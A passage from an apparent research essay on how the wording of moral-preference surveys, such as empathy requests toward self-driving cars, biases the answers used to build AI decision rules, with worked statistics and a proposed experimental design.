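Their own version tells respondents that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians, and doesn't ask them to be selfish. It raised the preference for swerving to 5.00 points, from 1.21 with the wording that mentioned only the passenger's position. Participants who read about themselves allotted about £30,000 more to the car that swerves under the new wording, but £10,040 less under the passenger-only wording. A second experiment with 300 people gave similar results.

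The researchers say their wording gave people a 50/50 chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. On that assumption, the risk of dying is 50% whatever the car does, so self-interest favours neither option. But the text participants read gave no odds, and nobody asked them what they had assumed. Someone who assumed an equal chance of being any of the eleven people would put their risk of dying at 1 in 11 if the car swerved and 10 in 11 if it stayed on course, much as in the task by Huang and colleagues.

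The wording may also have drawn more attention to the pedestrians, since it mentions them more often and says the respondent could be one of them. Martin and colleagues did not test a group that took only the pedestrians' viewpoint or a group that took no viewpoint. Their results show that the wording has a large effect, but not which wording is biased. We can't use the veil of ignorance to decide this either, since Rawls himself denied that people behind it would choose utilitarianism.

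### Adding the car to the veil

The veil of ignorance gives respondents an equal chance of being each person who could die. The self-driving car makes the decision but may have nothing to lose. To see what difference this makes, suppose respondents also had an equal chance of being the car, and that swerving would wreck it but staying on course would not. The table shows a respondent's chance of suffering a loss.

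| Case | Car included? | If the car swerves | If the car stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger, ten pedestrians | No | 1 in 11 | 10 in 11 |
| | Yes, with nothing to lose | 1 in 12 | 10 in 12 |
| | Yes, with something to lose | 2 in 12 | 10 in 12 |
| One passenger, one pedestrian | No | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| | Yes, with nothing to lose | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| | Yes, with something to lose | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

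If the car has nothing to lose, including it never changes which option is better. The extra position is also hard to make sense of, because a respondent could not turn out to be a car without experience. If the car does have something to lose, including it can decide a close case. In the last row, the loss of the car counts as much as a human death. Few people would accept that weight, but even a much smaller one would break the tie. A respondent who wrongly believed that the car dreads its own destruction would then favour hitting the pedestrian for that reason.

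Equal odds address self-interest, which may not be the main problem with imagining being a car. If the car has no stake, respondents who take its viewpoint have no life of their own to protect. Self-interest could return if they took "if you were the car" to mean sitting inside it. The experiments on passengers suggest that they would then become more protective of the people in the car, but no experiment has tested this reading. Equal odds also would not stop respondents from imagining reluctance or fear in the car and paying more attention to that than to the people at risk.

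One experiment suggests that making a car seem more like a person need not change which action people prefer. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) had 755 people rate decisions made by a human driver, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car whose intelligent driving system was named "Alina". Ratings ran from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable) and, across all the decisions, averaged 3.39 for the human, 3.11 for Alina and 2.86 for the unnamed car.

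Naming the car Alina made people somewhat more accepting of whatever it did. But with one person in the car and one on the road, they rated sacrificing the person in the car higher than sacrificing the pedestrian by almost the same margin in all three cases: 0.67 points for the human, 0.66 for Alina and 0.62 for the unnamed car. These participants judged Alina from outside, after the decision, and asking them to imagine being Alina could affect them differently.

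## How projects that collect moral input word their questions

When a respondent says that a self-driving car should swerve, her answer may become part of a rule for other accidents, including many she has never thought about. If the wording of the question changed her answer, it can also change the rule.

### From an answer to a rule

Noothigattu and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a rule of this kind from the Moral Machine. They had 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 choices each. One visitor's answer goes through these steps:

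1. The website generates a case in which the car must harm one group or another, using 20 kinds of character.
2. The visitor reads a question about what the car should do.
3. She picks one of two outcomes.
4. The researchers describe each outcome with numbers called *features*, such as how many people die and whether they are crossing legally. From her choices, a computer estimates how much weight she gives to each feature. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, plus a random amount, because people are not perfectly consistent.
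5. The computer averages everyone's weights into a single set.
6. Given a new accident, the system scores the possible outcomes, and a voting rule selects the winner. It is fast enough to do this in real time.

The final weights contain no record of the question in step 2, and other researchers can reuse them for years. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as one voter with 24 weights learned from Moral Machine answers. The country chooses whichever of two outcomes has the higher weighted sum of features. The researchers generated the dilemmas and 100 candidate policies at random, so they did not need to collect new answers. If the wording of the original question had biased the weights, these results would be biased too.

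Averaging is only one way to combine answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of method as a problem of social choice, because a system that affects many people has to act even when those people disagree. They compare methods using real preferences about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. A poor method can let a majority override everyone else, the danger named in the title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). When opinion is almost evenly divided, the wording of the question can determine which side is the majority.

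### Which viewpoint each question invites

In *Moral Machine*, his thesis on the website he helped to build, Awad (2017) writes that the site asks people "how an AV [autonomous vehicle] should behave in various situations". The question on the screen is "What should the self-driving car do?", and the welcome page tells visitors to judge as outside observers. This is close to the neutral wording, but visitors may not feel neutral. Frank and colleagues suspected that their observers thought like passengers because they often travelled by car, and the same could be true of the website's visitors.

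Some researchers want the answers they collect to influence policy. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) notes that Moral Machine answers conflicted with the German ethics commission's guidelines, and treats this as a strong reason to ask the public. But anyone who weighs public answers against expert guidelines has to show that the answers don't depend on how the questions were worded.

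Studies of kidney allocation also ask "should" questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, told participants to choose which of two patients "should receive priority for a kidney when only one is available". Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked who should get the kidney, but a pop-up message described the respondent as the person giving it. That message invites people to imagine being a human decision-maker and feeling responsible for the choice.

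The question about priority doesn't mention a machine. Researchers who train an AI system on the answers therefore assume that people want it to choose as a human should. Kneer and Viehoff's work on scarce resources gives a reason to doubt this assumption, since a respondent who pictures a doctor making the choice might favour the patient who would gain the most years of life, but want a machine to draw lots.

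*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an exercise in which the machine takes on the participant's viewpoint instead. In one version, an AI agent interviews each participant, who is told that it "will represent you in a group discussion" with other agents playing representatives of the public, governments and companies. In a second version, participants join the discussion themselves. In a third, an agent called the Policy Writer interviews them and then reasons alone. The researchers also ask whether a process "upheld ethical and moral standards", which requires judging a largely automated procedure from outside.

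None of these questions asks people to imagine being the machine. Adding a request to empathize would change how these projects work, and the new answers might not be comparable with those already collected.

### What developers decide before anyone answers

*Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026) identifies three choices that developers make before anyone votes: which features to include, which people to ask and how to frame the question. Its subtitle calls the influence of these choices "the invisible hand of developers".

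The choice of features limits what people can express. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the kidney patients differed in eight ways, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, drinks per day before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Someone who thought past kidney donors should come first could not express this. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* repeats a warning that if the features misrepresent the options, no method of combining answers can recover what people think.

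The Moral Machine shows the deaths in each outcome as certain. A real car would have only probabilities, but respondents cannot indicate how sure it should be that five shapes are people before it swerves into someone else. Respondents would probably gain more from considering this uncertainty than any other part of the car's situation, and no weight can represent it if the cases leave it out.

Visitors also have to choose one of two outcomes. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) warns that indecision can have several meanings. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother has to choose which of her two children will live, and any reason against choosing one applies equally to the other. Someone in her position might want to toss a coin. If she can only click on one outcome, the data will show a preference she doesn't have.

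The people who answer may not be typical either. The Moral Machine went viral, and its visitors decided for themselves whether to take part. *Moral Change or Noise?* had 1,410 participants but reports results only for the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People who return and pass attention checks are presumably more careful than average, so the wider public's answers may be less stable than those in the study.

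In Chen and Xie's experiment, mentioning a robot's programmers changed people's judgements of the robot. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and there is a little evidence that wording affects such ratings too. In a survey for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. The average rating differed by 17.7 points, but only one of the two differences was statistically significant. The paper also reports that only about 13% of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average. The survey is too small to show how large these effects usually are.

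How much a wording effect matters depends partly on why developers want the answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who rate a model's outputs. They may extend the designers' own judgement, provide independent evidence about moral or social facts, or have the authority to decide. Designers who want their own judgement extended can compare some of the ratings with their own. If the ratings serve as evidence, a wording effect is a measurement error, and asking more people won't remove it. If respondents have the authority to decide, a developer who chooses a wording that favours one answer takes part of the decision away from them.

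### How often people change their answers

Even when the wording stays the same, people do not always give the same answer. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On average, participants changed 10 to 18% of their answers to controversial cases. They were less consistent when the decision was difficult.

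*Moral Change or Noise?* used a similar design with more people. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. For each case, the researchers counted how often participants departed from their own most common answer. The average was between 6 and 20%. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

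The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed. Some people seemed to settle on a simpler method over time, considering fewer features, while others varied with no clear pattern. The models' error rates were 5 to 16% higher for people whose answers and methods were unstable than for stable participants.

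People who change their answers may be tired or may have changed their minds, and the answers alone do not show which. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney, to look for reasons. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, apparently because they were learning as they considered the cases. Six said they were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision.

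Ten participants weighed some feature in a way that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. For example, a person might ignore alcohol up to two drinks a day and count it heavily after that. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted developers to use it cautiously, with substantial human oversight. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these views are. They do show that people may change an answer as they reach a considered judgement, so a researcher who removed all inconsistency as noise would also remove some of this learning.

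Unstable answers are a particular problem for *active learning*, in which a computer uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) that the method assumes stable preferences, little noise and no effect of question order. An early answer that came from a passing reaction could influence which cases the person sees for the rest of the survey.

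### Random inconsistency and wording effects

Random inconsistency and wording effects can both distort a model's weights, but in different ways. Many models estimate weights on a scale of *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the share who approve divided by the share who don't. The log-odds are zero when opinion is evenly split and positive when a majority approves. If 71.1% approve of a sacrifice, the log-odds are ln(71.1/28.9), or 0.90. In the simplest model, with a single feature for whether the machine makes the sacrifice, this number is the feature's weight.

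Suppose 71.1% of people would approve if everyone answered consistently, but each answer has a 15% chance of being reversed. The share of approving answers is then 0.711 × 0.85 + 0.289 × 0.15, or 64.8%. Errors like these pull the result towards 50% but not past it, whereas a wording effect can push it past 50% because it moves answers in one direction. The table compares the two, with log-odds in brackets.

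| Approval with consistent answers | With 15% random errors | With a wording effect of 9.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 71.1% (0.90) | 64.8% (0.61) | 61.8% (0.48) |
| 54.0% (0.16) | 52.8% (0.11) | 44.7% (−0.21) |

The wording effect nearly halves the weight in the first row, but most people still approve of the sacrifice. In the second row, the same fall changes the result from majority approval to majority disapproval.

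Halving the weight can also reverse verdicts in other cases. Suppose the model learns from separate questions that people are reluctant to sacrifice a child, and gives this a weight of −0.60. When the one person in danger is a child, the total is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and the model makes the sacrifice. The wording effect lowers the total to 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12, and the model does not make the sacrifice. Random errors would probably not reverse the verdict, because they would shrink both weights. If answers to questions about children were equally inconsistent, the child's weight would shrink to about −0.41. The total would then be 0.61 − 0.41 = 0.20, and the model would still make the sacrifice.

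This protection is imperfect, because people are less consistent about difficult cases, so random errors shrink some weights more than others. Random errors also matter more for a model of a single person. Someone who makes 14 choices and gets 15% of them the wrong way round makes about two errors, which could distort her weights considerably. Across a large population, these errors mostly cancel out, apart from the pull towards 50%, which researchers can measure by repeating questions and then correct for. Repeating a question does not reveal a wording effect, because everyone sees the same wording each time. Collecting more answers, even forty million, would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

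Chen and Xie found the fall from 71.1% to 61.8% when they described the robot as programmed by engineers. This only illustrates how large a wording effect can be. An empathy request might have a smaller effect, none, or one in the opposite direction.

### The case for and against empathy requests

One argument for asking people to empathize is that someone clicking quickly through a survey may think harder about a case if she has to picture the scene. The emulation experiment by Ladak and colleagues suggests that such requests can direct attention to a machine's feelings, but this helps little if the machine has none.

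Asking respondents to empathize with the machine could also draw their attention to what it can detect. A respondent who imagines the scene through the car's sensors may notice that the software might be wrong about the five people, or that it cannot tell a doctor from a burglar. Both are good reasons to reconsider an answer. And if a machine did have interests of its own, a survey that never prompted respondents to consider them could miss something important.

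However, people who are asked to imagine the car's viewpoint aren't told what that viewpoint contains. They have to fill it in, and they are likely to use themselves as a model, as people did when He and colleagues asked them to predict a chatbot's choices. If what Eyal and colleagues found with couples carries over to machines, respondents may feel that they have understood the car without being any better informed about it.

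The request also draws attention to the car and away from the people it might hit. Respondents may follow it in different ways. If one imagines a frightened driver and another imagines a calculator, they are answering different questions, and the average of their answers is hard to interpret. Developers could correct for this only if they knew how the request had changed the answers.

In a survey whose answers will train a machine, the arguments against asking people to empathize with the system seem stronger than the arguments for it, because researchers can get most of the benefits by giving people accurate information and more time. Asking for empathy may be more useful in a workshop, where a facilitator can find out what people are imagining and correct their mistakes.

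### How to test an empathy request

A randomized experiment could show what the request does to judgements. Every respondent would read about the brake failure and answer "What should the car do?" Only the sentence before the question would vary:

- Neutral: no extra sentence.
- Objective: "Stay detached, and do not get caught up in the car's point of view."
- Imagine-self: "Imagine yourself in the car's place."
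- Imagine-other: "Imagine how the car's system registers the situation."

The most important comparisons are between the neutral group and each imagining group. The objective group would show whether detachment has its own effect, which earlier studies often did not separate from the effect of empathy. The experiment should also include a case that divides opinion almost evenly, because a modest effect could reverse the verdict there.

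After giving their verdicts, respondents would predict what the car would do in other situations, and earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers would need a driving system whose behaviour they had already recorded in simulations. The situations should include some where the car behaves differently from a human driver, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from its cameras. Otherwise, respondents could do well just by predicting what they would do themselves. They would also say whether they think the car can panic, feel fear or misidentify people.

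If the imagine-other group gave different verdicts and also predicted the car's behavior more accurately, they probably learned something from the request. If their verdicts differed but their predictions were no more accurate, and more of them thought the car was afraid, the difference would look like bias. The researchers could check by correcting the belief that the car was afraid and asking for the verdict again.

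The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Let *p* be the share who approve in the neutral group and *q* the share in another group. The number of people per wording is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. To detect a fall from 71% to 62%, the formula gives about 430 people per wording, or 1,720 across the four wordings. With about 250 per group, as in Chen and Xie's experiment, the chance of detecting that fall would be a little under 60%. Detecting a five-point fall, from 71% to 66%, would require about 1,350 people per wording. A strict correction for comparing three groups with the neutral one would raise the 430 to about 570.

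An empathy request could still push people's answers in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. To check for this, the researchers could question respondents twice, two weeks apart. One group would get the neutral wording both times, and the other would get the neutral wording once and an empathy request once. Some people change their answers even when the wording stays the same, so the first group is needed for comparison. If 15% of the first group and 25% of the second changed their answers, the request would have affected some people even if the overall percentages were identical.

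### Other ways to word the question

Researchers can describe the machine's viewpoint instead of asking people to imagine it. The question might read: "The cameras have detected five shapes on the crossing. The software estimates a 60% chance that they are people. The car does not steer differently under pressure. What should it do?" Engineers can check each of these statements, and respondents do not have to guess. But developers still choose which facts to include, and a different true statement might lead people to the opposite judgement. The description also has to include what the engineers don't know, such as how the network produced the 60% estimate.

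Asking what the designers should do, as Chen and Xie did with one group, assigns the decision to the people who make it. It encourages respondents to think about a rule for every car, and does not require them to treat the car as a moral agent. But it can get a different answer from asking what the car should do, so researchers should use it only when they want to know about design. The word "program" is also misleading for a trained network, since nobody writes the rule directly. It would be more accurate to ask, "Which behaviour should the engineers require before they release the car?"

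Projects can also ask about overall results. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asked people to compare the outcomes of allocating hearts, rather than individual decisions about who should receive one. About 40 comparisons per person were enough to estimate how much they valued different outcomes. The researchers then searched for a policy that produced the outcomes people valued. This policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

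These scores depend on the preferences people expressed. If the wording of the comparisons had biased the answers, it would have biased both the policy and its scores, so researchers could not detect the problem from a high score. Questions about outcomes also leave out objections to how an outcome comes about. Someone might prefer a year with fewer road deaths but object to a car that deliberately steers into a bystander. For cars, researchers would probably need to ask both which results people prefer and which acts they would prohibit.

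A veil of ignorance can reduce self-interest, but it does not correct false beliefs about the machine. An interview is better suited to that because the interviewer can ask what a respondent assumes about the car and let her say she is undecided. If an AI agent conducts the interview and then speaks for her, she needs a chance to check what it says.

A project can randomly assign people to different wordings of a question and publish the results for each. If 71% approve of a sacrifice with one wording and 62% with another, the majority verdict is the same, but if the figures are 54% and 45%, the verdict depends on the wording. In that case, the developers should not have a model simply average the answers. Someone has to decide which wording should guide the machine's behaviour, and explain that choice to the people whose answers it uses.
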